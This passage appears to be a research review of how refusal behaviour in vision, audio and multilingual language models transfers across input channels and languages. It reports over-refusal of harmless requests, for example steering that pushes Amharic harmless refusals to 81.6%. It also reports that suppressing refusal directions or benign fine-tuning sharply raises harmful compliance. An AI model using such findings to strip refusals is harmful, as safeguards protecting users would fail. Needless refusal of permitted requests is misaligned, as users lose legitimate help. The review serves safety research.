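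Qwen3-VL-8B appears in both studies and shows this pattern. With a blank image, its refusals of harmful requests rose from 97.0% to 98.5% in the first study and from 96.9% to 98.5% in the second, but its refusals of harmless requests that sound risky rose from 50.3% to 77.6%.

The word "primarily" is defensible even on Zhang and colleagues' data. In all 22 of their settings, the gap in refusal rates between harmful and harmless typed requests was larger than the change the blank image caused in either group. The image had its largest effect on Qwen3-VL-2B, where the gap was 50 points and the change was 34 points.

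The phrase "not the image" is too strong, because in the first study an image could have a large effect on refusal even when its harmful content had little. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of unrelated harmless questions without an image, 37.1% with an ordinary photograph and 41.6% with a harmful picture. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with an ordinary photograph (19.2%) than with a harmful picture (17.4%). The blank-image study cannot measure the effect of harmful content because its images contained none.

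### The refusal direction in audio models

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) asked whether refusals of spoken requests depend on a model's audio components or on its underlying language model. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subjects and converted them all to synthetic speech. For each of five models, they divided the probability that a reply would begin like a refusal ("I'm sorry") by the probability that it would begin like an answer ("Sure"). The logarithm of this ratio is the refusal margin.

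In Qwen2.5-Omni, the average margin of refusal over compliance was 6.85, which means a refusing start was about 940 times as likely as a complying one. Removing the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests at one middle layer of the language model lowered the margin by 7.10, making the two starts about equally likely. Removing the corresponding direction where audio enters the language model lowered it by only 0.01. In the other four models, the largest effects also came from the middle or later layers of the language model.

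A direction computed from typed requests had 99% as much effect on spoken requests as one computed from speech, although the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.76. This is strong evidence that much of the audio model's refusal behaviour came from the text model. But each recording was a word-for-word reading of a typed request, so the model may have converted the speech internally into something like a transcript. The result may not extend to harm conveyed by tone or background sounds.

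The direction captures more than harmfulness, because the harmless requests came from templates while the harmful ones had more natural wording. When Foo and Lee recomputed the direction with naturally worded harmless requests, the effect fell from 7.10 to 1.79. The margin also measures only the start of a reply. Removing the direction turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni and none in DeSTA2.5, even though it lowered the margin by similar amounts in both.

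Harmfulness could be read from layers well before those on which refusal most depended. At an early layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, projecting onto a single direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing that direction there lowered the margin by only 0.10. Later layers may have restored some of the removed information. Even so, being able to read harmfulness from a layer does not show that refusal depends on that layer.

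### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may also recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that this happened when they trained three audio models further on harmless spoken questions and answers. The rate of harmful answers to spoken requests often rose, in the worst case (Kimi-Audio) from 4.6% to 87.1%.

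This training changed only the language model and left the audio encoder frozen, so each recording still entered the language model as the same vectors. If a developer had matched speech to text at the language model's input, the match would have stayed just as good while refusals fell sharply.

When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on audio recordings, its average projection on the refusal direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34, and harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 20.2%. When they trained it on transcripts of the same recordings instead, the projection barely changed and harmful answers fell to 2.1%. The training channel can therefore matter even when the words are the same. But Qwen2.5-Omni showed the reverse pattern, with 16.4% harmful answers after training on text and 9.4% after training on audio.

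The evidence that the models still recognised harm is indirect. A frozen encoder preserves the information in the recording, but the model may identify harm in later layers, which did change. Scores on a reasoning test fell by at most 5.3 points, so general ability mostly survived, but the test doesn't measure recognition of harm. The refusal direction for Qwen2.5-Omni is also unreliable because it came from 519 refused requests and only one answered request.

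A typed instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced harmful answers to below 1% on one of the two tests, which suggests that the models could still identify harmful requests. But Roh and colleagues did not report how often the instruction made the models refuse harmless recordings, and a similar instruction made LLaVA-1.5 refuse neutral images as often as toxic ones.

*Compositional Unalignment* (2026), an audit of vision-language models, judges recognition separately from refusal, which gives four possible outcomes:

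| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Shows no awareness of the hazard | Blind refusal | Deflection |

Applying this method to the audio models before and after training would test the claim more directly. If the models still recognised harm, many of the new harmful answers should be informed compliance. The method would give a minimum count of these answers, because a model can recognise a hazard without mentioning it.

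### Matching only the representation of harmfulness

If a model can recognize a request as harmful without refusing it, matching how harmful the request appears across channels does not ensure that refusal carries over. Suppose a model refuses when u + v exceeds 2, where u is how harmful the request appears and v is a readiness to refuse that varies with the channel. A harmful typed request has u = 3 and v = 0, so the model refuses it. The same request in speech has u = 3 and v = −1.5, which total 1.5, so the model answers. The harmfulness representations match perfectly, but the guarantee for class-conditional matching does not apply because the decision also depends on v.

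The blank-image experiments may provide a real example. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on text models that found a signal of harmfulness at the end of the request and a separate refusal signal at the end of the whole input. An image placed after the request cannot change the first signal, yet refusals still change. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the model reassesses the harm at later positions.

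A developer therefore needs to match the representations that the refusal decision depends on, or train refusal in the target channel as well. Testing separately whether the model recognizes harm would help show which is needed. If a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 harmful recordings and mentions the danger in 30 of those answers, better matching of harmfulness representations would probably help only with the other ten. The 30 answers that mention the danger need a lower refusal threshold for speech or more refusal training with recordings.

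## Refusal directions across languages

In Foo and Lee's experiment, a refusal direction computed from typed requests worked almost as well on recordings of the same words. Translation is a harder test of whether a direction carries over, because it keeps the meaning but changes the words. Wang and colleagues ran this test in 14 languages. They built a dataset called PolyRefuse by translating harmful and harmless English requests with Google Translate, and tested models on 572 harmful requests in each language. Because every language has the same requests, the base rates are equal and the translation theorem's lower bound for refusals is zero, so any failure must have another cause.

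### A shared direction and uneven refusals

Answers in other languages were translated back into English, and a classifier called WildGuard judged whether each answer was a refusal. Gemma 2 9B complied with 0.4% of the harmful requests in English and 56.6% in Yoruba, a West African language. Its compliance rate stayed below 8% in the other 12 languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

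Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were nearly parallel. Suppressing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language, and suppressing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect. Adding the English direction to Gemma's activations reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba it only fell from 58% to 28%. This is good causal evidence that refusals in many languages depend on a common direction.

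However, before computing each direction, they discarded the harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer. The directions therefore describe requests for which refusal already works, and may provide little information about the others.

They also found that harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in other languages than in English. The harmful requests that models answered lay between the two groups. They concluded that this weak separation is a key reason refusals fail despite the shared direction.

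### How parallel directions can go with failed refusals

Suppose the first coordinate is the projection from the earlier bell-curve example, with a refusal threshold of 2, and the second depends only on the language. The table compares English with two invented languages, one where the groups overlap and one where both groups have shifted down.

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Missed refusals | Over-refusal | Both error rates at the language's own best threshold |
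|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Overlapping | (1.5, 3) | (2.5, 3) | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Shifted | (−3, 3) | (1, 3) | 84% | 0% | 2% |

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 0) for English, (1, 0) for the overlapping language and (4, 0) for the shifted one. All three directions are parallel, with a cosine similarity of 1. Cosine similarity does not measure how far apart the groups are or where they lie relative to the threshold.

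In the Ben-David bound, the best joint error λ* is large for English and the overlapping language, even though the same rule is best for both. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, λ* is 0.02 + 0.31 = 0.33. It is nearly the same for English and the shifted language, at 0.31, because a single threshold has to classify requests in both. Adding 3 to the first coordinate of every request in the shifted language would reduce λ* to about 0.05, but no such correction would help the overlapping language.

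### Overlap or a shift?

Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score. For each request, a is its average distance to the others in its own group, and b is its average distance to those in the other group. The request's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, so if a is 4 and b is 5, it is 0.2. The overall score is the average over all requests.

| Language | Llama compliance | Llama silhouette | Gemma compliance | Gemma silhouette |
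|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Korean | 29.2% | 0.25 | 7.9% | 0.29 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

English has the best silhouette score in both models, as the overlap explanation predicts. But among the other languages here, Llama tends to comply more often where the score is better, contrary to that explanation. Like the retrieval accuracy that correlated with falling toxicity after English training, the silhouette score is calculated from every coordinate, so it can fail to reflect differences along the refusal direction.

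Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that the problem is mainly a shift. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and also tested how often models refused 500 harmless requests in each. Three models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten languages with the most web text and 43.9% in the six with the least. In those six languages, they refused only about 10% of harmless requests.

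A direction computed from the ten well-covered languages still distinguished harmful from harmless requests in the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a larger projection onto this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests had smaller projections than in the well-covered languages, as in the shifted language above.

As in the blank-image study, we can calculate the separation d′ and the refusal threshold c from their published refusal rates. Both values describe the models' actual decisions.

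| Model and language | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 92.7% | 0.4% | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 97.9% | 2.0% | 4.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Burmese | 54.9% | 3.8% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 66.6% | 30.4% | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 89.5% | 0.4% | 3.9 | 0.7 |
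| Qwen2.5 7B, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Swahili and Burmese have both problems, a higher threshold than English and about half its separation. For Gemma in Yoruba, the threshold is the same as in English, so the failure is due entirely to lost separation. The paper's title is therefore too strong a description of these decisions.

The Amharic results are the strongest evidence for the paper's argument. Qwen's decisions in Amharic don't distinguish harmful from harmless requests at all, but its representations contain information about which are which. That information may be limited. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width, a success rate of 85% in the pairwise comparison corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5, and even the best threshold would misclassify 23% of harmful requests and 23% of harmless ones.

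The harmless requests in PolyRefuse are also ordinary instructions, which differ from the harmful ones in style and topic as well as in harm. Matched pairs, in which only the harmful words change, provide a stricter test. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) used such pairs in *Minionese* and found that harm was usually still detectable, but below the refusal threshold, in languages with a moderate amount of training text. In some of the languages with the least training text, the separation between harmful and harmless requests collapsed.

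### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Only one language in the original PolyRefuse, Yoruba, had very little training data, so the results for it might not have held for other such languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (a close relative of Persian), and tested one model, Qwen2.5 14B.

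| Language | Compliance | Silhouette | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |

Here compliance does rise as separation falls, except that Tajik and Bashkir are swapped. Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir (from 88%) and Tajik (from 92%). It also about halved Gemma's compliance in Yoruba, so the partial effect isn't unique to one language or model.

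Ivanova also tested whether directions computed from these languages influence refusals elsewhere, by suppressing each one and measuring the rise in compliance. The raw increases are hard to compare because a language that starts at 92% can rise by only eight points. She therefore divided each change by the room left for an increase:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

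Suppressing the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%. This 9.8-point rise is 81% of the possible increase, so the English direction matters for the few refusals of Bashkir requests. Suppressing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English, where compliance rose from 4.9% to 5.9%.

The correction works less well for decreases. When Ivanova suppressed the Bashkir direction, compliance in Bashkir itself fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, which gives a Δ of −1.30. The score looks extreme because it divides the 15.7-point fall by the 12.1 points that compliance could have risen. Relative to the starting rate, compliance fell by 18%.

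She concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik, the languages in which the model complied most often, do not reliably affect refusals in any language. This holds fairly well for Bashkir but is too strong for Tajik. Suppressing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, although suppressing the English direction raised it more in both languages.

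Ivanova's results come from one model and machine translations. She checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. A translation that loses the harmful meaning would make compliance look worse and separation weaker, even if the model handled the translated request correctly.

### When geometry and behaviour disagree

In Ivanova's main comparison, at layer 30, the Bashkir refusal direction was almost at right angles to the English one, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Tajik also diverged from English at that layer, although suppressing the Tajik direction affected refusals in English. Both languages aligned better with English at other layers, which for Bashkir were layers 35 to 40. Comparing directions at only one layer can therefore miss a similarity at other layers.

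*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* reports similar geometry for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. It measures how much of the English refusal direction r_en is present in the corresponding direction r_ℓ for another language:

retained share = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

At one middle layer, the retained share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language, and negative in several. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, with a retained share of 27% and a cosine similarity of 0.46. The retained share is the cosine similarity multiplied by the ratio of the two vectors' lengths, so the Swahili vector pointed in a different direction from the English one and was only about 59% as long. The overlapping language in the earlier sketch would retain 25%, even though its direction is parallel to the English one. A low share can therefore mean different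 directions, weaker separation or both. The paper did not measure refusals, so its results don't show how much these differences affect the models' behavior.

Adding the English direction can still cause refusals in Bashkir when the cosine similarity between the two languages' directions is near zero. Suppose that harmless Bashkir requests are at (0, 0), harmful ones are at (0, 4), and the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2. The Bashkir direction is then (0, 4), at right angles to the English direction of (4, 0), and the model answers every request. Adding (4, 0) moves the harmless requests to (4, 0) and the harmful ones to (4, 4), so the model refuses all of them. In this example, the later layers respond to the English direction in Bashkir too, but harmful Bashkir requests don't produce it by themselves.

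### Fewer harmful answers without better discrimination

In that example, compliance with harmful requests falls from 100% to zero, but the model is no better at telling them from harmless ones. Wang et al. and Ivanova both tested adding a direction on harmful requests only. Their results show that the direction can produce refusals in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik, but not that the model would refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

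Aziz and colleagues report a case in which steering made a model refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. When they applied AdaSteer, an existing steering method, to Qwen2.5 7B in Amharic, refusals of harmful requests rose from 4.4% to 71.9%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 81.6%.

Their own method tries to apply the correction selectively. A small classifier uses the model's representation to classify each request as harmful or harmless. The method adds the refusal direction for requests classified as harmful and removes it for the rest. They trained the classifier on data from the well-covered languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. Across three models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%.

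The few dozen labelled requests from the target language mattered most for Llama. It originally refused harmful requests 26.6 percentage points more often than harmless ones. With a classifier trained only on the well-covered languages, this gap shrank to 19.0 points, but with the target examples it grew to 41.5. This fits the theoretical point that some information about the target has to come from outside the unlabelled data.

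The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen still didn't refuse, but adding the direction had failed to produce a refusal. The figure for Gemma was only 6%, so nearly all of Gemma's failures to refuse came from classifier errors. A better classifier would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen, which may need further refusal training in these languages.

### Models that seem safe because they do not understand

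A model that does not understand a harmful request can fail to refuse it without giving a harmful answer. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites evidence that models follow instructions less reliably and less safely in languages with fewer resources. These two effects can partly hide each other.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested models that accept images by giving them harmful typed questions in 12 languages, along with a plain black image. One model, PALO, had learned most of its languages from translated instructions late in training. It gave unsafe answers to 24–33% of the questions in languages such as English, Spanish and French, but to only 6% in Bengali and 4% in Urdu.

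PALO rarely refused in Bengali or Urdu either. It often described things that weren't in the image, repeated filler text or wrote about something unrelated. Malik and colleagues call this "safety-by-failure".

This kind of safety can disappear as a model improves. Suppose a model understands 10% of harmful requests in a language and gives harmful answers to 40% of those, so its overall rate of harmful answers is 4%. If further training raises comprehension to 90% without changing how often the model refuses what it understands, the rate rises to 36%.

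Qwen3-VL, which was trained on multilingual data throughout, showed the opposite pattern to PALO. It gave unsafe answers least often in English (3%) and most often in Bengali (16%). This supports the idea that PALO's low rates came from poor comprehension, although the two models differ in many other ways, including their safety training.

The same thing happened with harmful instructions written in the image. PALO answered up to 35% of the English instructions unsafely, but at most 4% of those in Bengali, Hindi or Urdu, which it almost never refused. Qwen3-VL answered 5% to 16% unsafely and refused 4% to 21%, depending on the languages. Malik and colleagues take its refusals as evidence that it reads and rejects the harmful instructions. But at least 63% of its answers were neither unsafe nor refusals, so it may still have misread many of the instructions. Other answers in that group may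 have been harmless and useful.

When a model doesn't understand a harmful request and replies with meaningless text, the scoring method determines whether the reply counts as safe or unsafe. Malik and colleagues instructed their judge to count meaningless text as safe, which lowered the rate of unsafe answers. PolyRefuse counts every answer that is not a refusal as compliance, so the same text would raise its compliance rates. In Ivanova's Belarusian test, for example, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the harmful requests, but only 16% of the requests counted as successful attacks.

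## Harm that exists only in the voice, the scene or the combination of inputs

A request and its translation normally deserve the same answer, and so do a typed sentence and a recording of someone reading it aloud. The exceptions are requests with harmless words that become risky because of who is speaking or what is happening around the speaker. For example, a voice assistant should tell an adult how to drill holes in a wall, but if a child asks, it should suggest finding an adult. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether speech models make such distinctions.

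### Risks in the words and risks in the audio

VoxSafeBench has 22 tasks in English and Chinese, covering safety, fairness and privacy. In 16,248 of its 26,372 items, the risk is in the words. These items come as typed text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background noise. The other 10,124 items have harmless words and exist only as audio. In one, someone with slurred speech asks for driving directions home. In another, someone asks about the most graphic scenes in horror films while a child can be heard in the background.

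When the words were openly harmful, models refused about as often in speech as in text. In English, Qwen3-Omni refused 98.0% of typed requests and 98.2% of clean recordings, while Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% and 92.1%. This fits Foo and Lee's finding that a refusal direction computed from typed requests works almost as well on recordings. Protection of private data carried over less well to speech. Gemini-3-Pro leaked credentials such as account numbers in response to 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clean recordings.

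For risks that exist only in the audio, a response counts as appropriate if it names the cue and then either warns the user or declines. Every request came with a general reminder that the voice, the delivery and the background might matter. For requests that involve a child, the table shows how often (%) some of the models recognised the child when asked directly, and how often they responded appropriately to the original request.

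| Model | Child speaking, recognised | Child speaking, appropriate response | Child in background, recognised | Child in background, appropriate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.3 | 0.3 | 43.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 57.5 | 0.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 90.0 | 0.5 | 91.5 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni, with reasoning | 92.0 | 18.5 | 96.0 | 49.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.1 | 39.5 | 84.5 | 42.5 |

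The models did best with slurred speech, where Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately 76.1% of the time. No model responded appropriately more than 20% of the time when an angry speaker asked about something dangerous, such as how to use a freshly sharpened knife. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Could the models hear the cue?

Low scores would be hard to interpret if the words revealed the risk or the recordings were unclear. A text model and then a human reviewer checked that each transcript was harmless by itself. Wang and colleagues discarded synthetic clips if a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong. Three annotators then listened to 200 items and identified most cues in 97.5% to 99.0% of clips and emotion in 91.2%.

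Most of the speech is synthetic, so three adults also recorded some of the scripts. Average scores with their recordings differed from those with synthetic speech by at most 3.2 percentage points. The recordings did not include children's voices or slurred speech. Annotators could hear those cues in the synthetic speech, but their results don't show that the cues were realistic.

The scoring is strict. Kimi-Audio directly answered only 17.5% of the requests from angry speakers but earned credit for just 1.3%. The remaining responses were broken, off topic or generic, and some may have been cautious without mentioning the anger. The tests also provide little evidence about unnecessary warnings. For unsafe background scenes, Wang and colleagues added harmless versions of the clips, and models judged 46.9% of the unsafe clips and 90.8% of the harmless ones correctly. They did not report a similar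 figure for adults asking the questions that a model should not answer for a child.

### Missing the cue, ignoring it, or not knowing what to do

VoxSafeBench separates three causes of failure by asking the model about the cue directly and by writing the cue into the transcript, for example "The speaker is a child":

- The model misses the cue. Kimi-Audio almost never recognised a child's voice, even when asked.
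- The model can recognise the cue and responds well to the written version, but does not act on the audio. With a child's voice, this explains most of Gemini-3-Pro's failures.
- The model does not know the right response. Even with the speaker's anger written out, Gemini-3-Pro responded appropriately only 32% of the time.

The direct question also prompts the model to listen for the speaker's age. Qwen3-Omni's 90% result therefore shows that it can identify the age from the recording when asked, but not that it does so while answering a question about drills.

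In *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged each recording's vectors at every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio, then trained linear classifiers on the averages to predict the speaker's age group, gender and emotion. Accuracy was high in the first seven layers, dropped at the next one and eventually fell close to chance. Across the layers that process a request's meaning, the representations of recordings of a child and an adult asking the same question grew more alike. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training that focuses on the content of speech. Such training already pushes a recording's representation towards that of its transcript, as paired matching does.

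### Why exact matching to the transcript must fail

Suppose the match is perfect, so that a recording's representation z depends only on its transcript t. Let p(t) be the chance that a request with that transcript should be refused, where refusing includes sending a child to an adult. The model cannot tell apart two recordings with the same transcript, so it refuses both with the same probability q. Its error rate on that transcript is

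q(1 − p(t)) + (1 − q)p(t)

This is a weighted average of 1 − p(t) and p(t), so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. Averaging over all transcripts gives

ε_T ≥ average of min(p(t), 1 − p(t))

Suppose 100 people ask how to drill holes in a wall, and 30 of them are children. Then p(t) is 0.3 and the error rate is at least 30%.

| Rule | Children given instructions | Adults refused | Total errors |
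|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Refuse half at random | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 70 | 70 |

A better refusal head or more training data would not help, because the bound holds for every rule that uses z. Moving the threshold would not help either, because children and adults have the same refusal rate at every threshold and the separation d′ is zero. In the guarantee for paired inputs, all of the 30% comes from pairs with different correct answers.

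A developer could easily overlook the problem. If such questions make up 2% of all requests and every other transcript has one clear answer, the bound on the overall error rate is only 0.6%, even though the rule with the fewest errors gives instructions to every child who asks one.

Typed requests have the same limitation, because a child can type the question too, and the text may not reveal the writer's age. A voice can help the model recognize that a child is asking, but matching speech representations exactly to those of text removes that information.

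The match need not be perfect to cause trouble. For a given transcript, let τ be the total variation distance between the representations of children's and adults' recordings. The refusal rates for the two groups can then differ by at most τ, so

missed-refusal rate + over-refusal rate ≥ 1 − τ

With τ = 0.2, a model that refuses 5% of the adults must give instructions to at least 75% of the children.

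The argument still applies if the transcript alone determines just the part of z that controls refusal. The rest of z could record the speaker's age perfectly without changing any decision. Qwen3-Omni may be close to this case, as it can usually identify a child's voice but answered 98.2% of the children's questions directly. Matching along the refusal direction causes the errors when the correct answers differ, though it was enough when they agreed.

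*Understanding and Constructing Latent Modality Structures in Multi-modal Representation Learning* (2023) proves a more general result about the information gap, the difference between how much information each channel carries about the correct answer. When two channels have exactly matching representations, the lowest achievable log loss rises by at least this gap. In the drill example, the voice determines the answer and the words carry no information about it, so the gap is 0.88 bits. The result holds for any one-to-one relation between the two representations, so shifting every recording's representation by the same vector would not avoid the increase. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, training by alignment loses information that only one channel carries.

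### When the source has no similar inputs

A different problem arises when recordings contain something that no typed request resembles, such as an alarm in the background. Even if the representation captures the alarm perfectly, the typed requests provide no evidence about how the model should respond to it. Zhilin Zhao gives a short proof for this missing-support problem.

Suppose inputs that never occur in the source make up a share a of the target. As with the unmatched photographs earlier, two labelling rules that give opposite answers on these inputs but agree on all others fit the source data equally well. Any decision the model makes on one of these inputs is wrong under one of the rules, so its error rates under the two rules sum to at least a, and one of them is at least a/2. If 20% of recordings contain sounds that never occur in the source, the model errs on at least 10% of all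 recordings under one of the rules.

Labels would solve this problem but not the transcript problem. A developer could start to train the right responses with 200 labelled recordings that contain alarms. But suppose a model's representation depends only on the transcript, and it is trained on 200 labelled recordings of the drill question, 60 of them from children. It would estimate p(t) as 0.3 but still could not distinguish the children from the other speakers.

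Matching can also replace the problem of missing support with the transcript problem. If the encoder maps a slurred request onto its typed version, the recording is no longer unfamiliar to the model, but the representation loses the evidence that the speaker may be drunk. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* notes that transfer requires the source distribution to cover the target, not to equal it, so exact matching is often stricter than necessary. It also notes that the error caused by discarding information is unobservable, and suggests penalising the encoder when the original input cannot be reconstructed from z. For speech, this penalty would help preserve information about the voice, but it would not ensure that refusals depend on that information.

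### Images and text that are harmless apart

Sometimes neither input contains the risk. Consider two photographs and two typed questions, in all four combinations.

| | "Should I take another step forward?" | "Can I mix this with vinegar?" |
|---|---|---|
| View down from the edge of a roof | warn | answer |
| Bottle of bleach | answer | warn |

Each question needs a warning with one photograph and an ordinary answer with the other. If the four combinations are equally common, p(t) is ½ for both questions, so any rule that uses only the text is wrong half the time. The same is true of any rule that uses only the image.

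Scoring the image and the text separately and adding the scores also fails. Suppose the model warns whenever the total exceeds a threshold c. To get both warnings right, the four scores must add up to more than 2c. To get both ordinary answers right, the same four scores must add up to 2c or less. These conditions contradict each other, so at least one of the four decisions will be wrong unless the model judges the image and text in combination.

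Matching images to captions can still help if the caption includes the detail that reveals the danger. For example, the caption "The view straight down from the edge of a roof" would let a text model recognise that the question about stepping forward is dangerous. The caption "A city seen from above" might not, in which case the lower bound applies with the caption and question in place of the transcript.

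*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIUO, a benchmark of images and text that are harmless separately but unsafe together. In one example, a photograph looking down from a rooftop accompanies a request for encouragement to explore new worlds. Together, they suggest that the user may be thinking of suicide. People wrote 167 of the cases. GPT-4o proposed questions about 2,000 photographs for the others, and human reviewers rejected most of the questions, leaving 102 cases. Safety filters from two commercial providers rated about 95% of the inputs as harmless.

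Human judges assessed answers from 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Thirteen gave safe answers less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, reached 53.3%. Because a model could score 100% on safety by refusing everything, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* also measures whether answers are useful. An automated judge rated 50.9% of GPT-4o's answers to the human-written cases safe, 95.8% useful and 46.7% both. The benchmark does not pair its cases with harmless counterparts, so it cannot show whether a model distinguishes a dangerous combination from a similar harmless one.

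### Training on contrasting questions about the same image

The audit *Compositional Unalignment* tested whether a small amount of target data could improve these scores. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, wrote two questions about each of 700 ordinary photographs, one harmless and one harmful only in combination with the photograph. Pairing each harmless question with a helpful answer and each harmful one with a refusal produced 1,400 training examples, none from SIUO.

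The audit compared this training with Pragma-VL, a method that includes reinforcement learning and uses about 123,000 annotated items. The Pragma-VL rows below show the version with the higher safety score.

| Model | Training | Safe answers on SIUO | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,400 contrasting examples | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pragma-VL | 61.1% | 42.3% |
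| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 13.2% | 0.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,400 contrasting examples | 73.7% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Pragma-VL | 68.9% | 25.0% |

The small dataset did better on both measures, probably because it was made for this kind of harm. Each photograph appears once with each kind of question, so a model cannot succeed in training by refusing certain photographs. It could still succeed by recognising typical wording in the harmful questions. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) prevents this by keeping the question fixed and changing the image so that the correct answer changes. It reports a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal on three types of model. A dataset with all four combinations, as in the roof and bleach example, would rule out both shortcuts.

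The audit's safety scores are less certain for two reasons. Qwen3-VL-32B both wrote the training examples and judged the answers, so its scores may favour refusals written in its own style. The audit also measured over-refusal by searching for stock phrases in the answers to harmless VLGuard requests. Harmless questions about the photographs in SIUO would be a harder test.

The audit argues that training can differ in robustness even when scores are similar. In the trained Qwen model, harmful combinations were easy to distinguish from harmless ones, but removing the directions that best distinguished them hardly affected refusals. This is another case in which recognizing harm did not control refusal. A different intervention on the activations cut safe answers by up to 65 percentage points and also weakened refusals of openly harmful text, which suggests that refusals of harmful combinations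 and of openly harmful text share a mechanism.

### Describing the voice or the scene in words

An obvious way around the transcript bound is to add the missing information to the text. If "The speaker is a child" comes before the drill question, the two kinds of request no longer have the same text, and a model that refuses correctly in text can do so again. *SafeGRPO* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. It prompts the model to describe the image, judge the image and the text separately, and then judge their combination before answering.

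VoxSafeBench shows how much a perfect description of the cue would help. The table gives the percentage of appropriate responses to the recording and to a transcript that includes the cue in writing. The last column gives the best result from three strong text models given the written cue.

| Cue | Gemini-3-Pro, audio | Gemini-3-Pro, written | Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, audio | Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, written | Best text model |
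|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child speaking | 39.5 | 85.0 | 18.5 | 58.0 | 92.5 |
| Angry speaker | 16.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 22.0 | 88.8 |
| Slurred speech | 76.1 | 92.0 | 25.9 | 62.5 | 100.0 |
| Child in background | 42.5 | 75.0 | 49.3 | 68.0 | 99.5 |
| Unsafe content in background | 50.9 | 85.0 | 13.8 | 48.5 | 100.0 |
| Other people within earshot | 94.3 | 100.0 | 50.3 | 72.0 | 100.0 |

The written cue closes 86% of the gap between Gemini-3-Pro's score on audio and the best text model's score when the speaker is a child, but only 22% when the speaker is angry. The text models' scores show that the right response can be learned from text, but the speech models haven't learned it well enough for the written cue to be sufficient.

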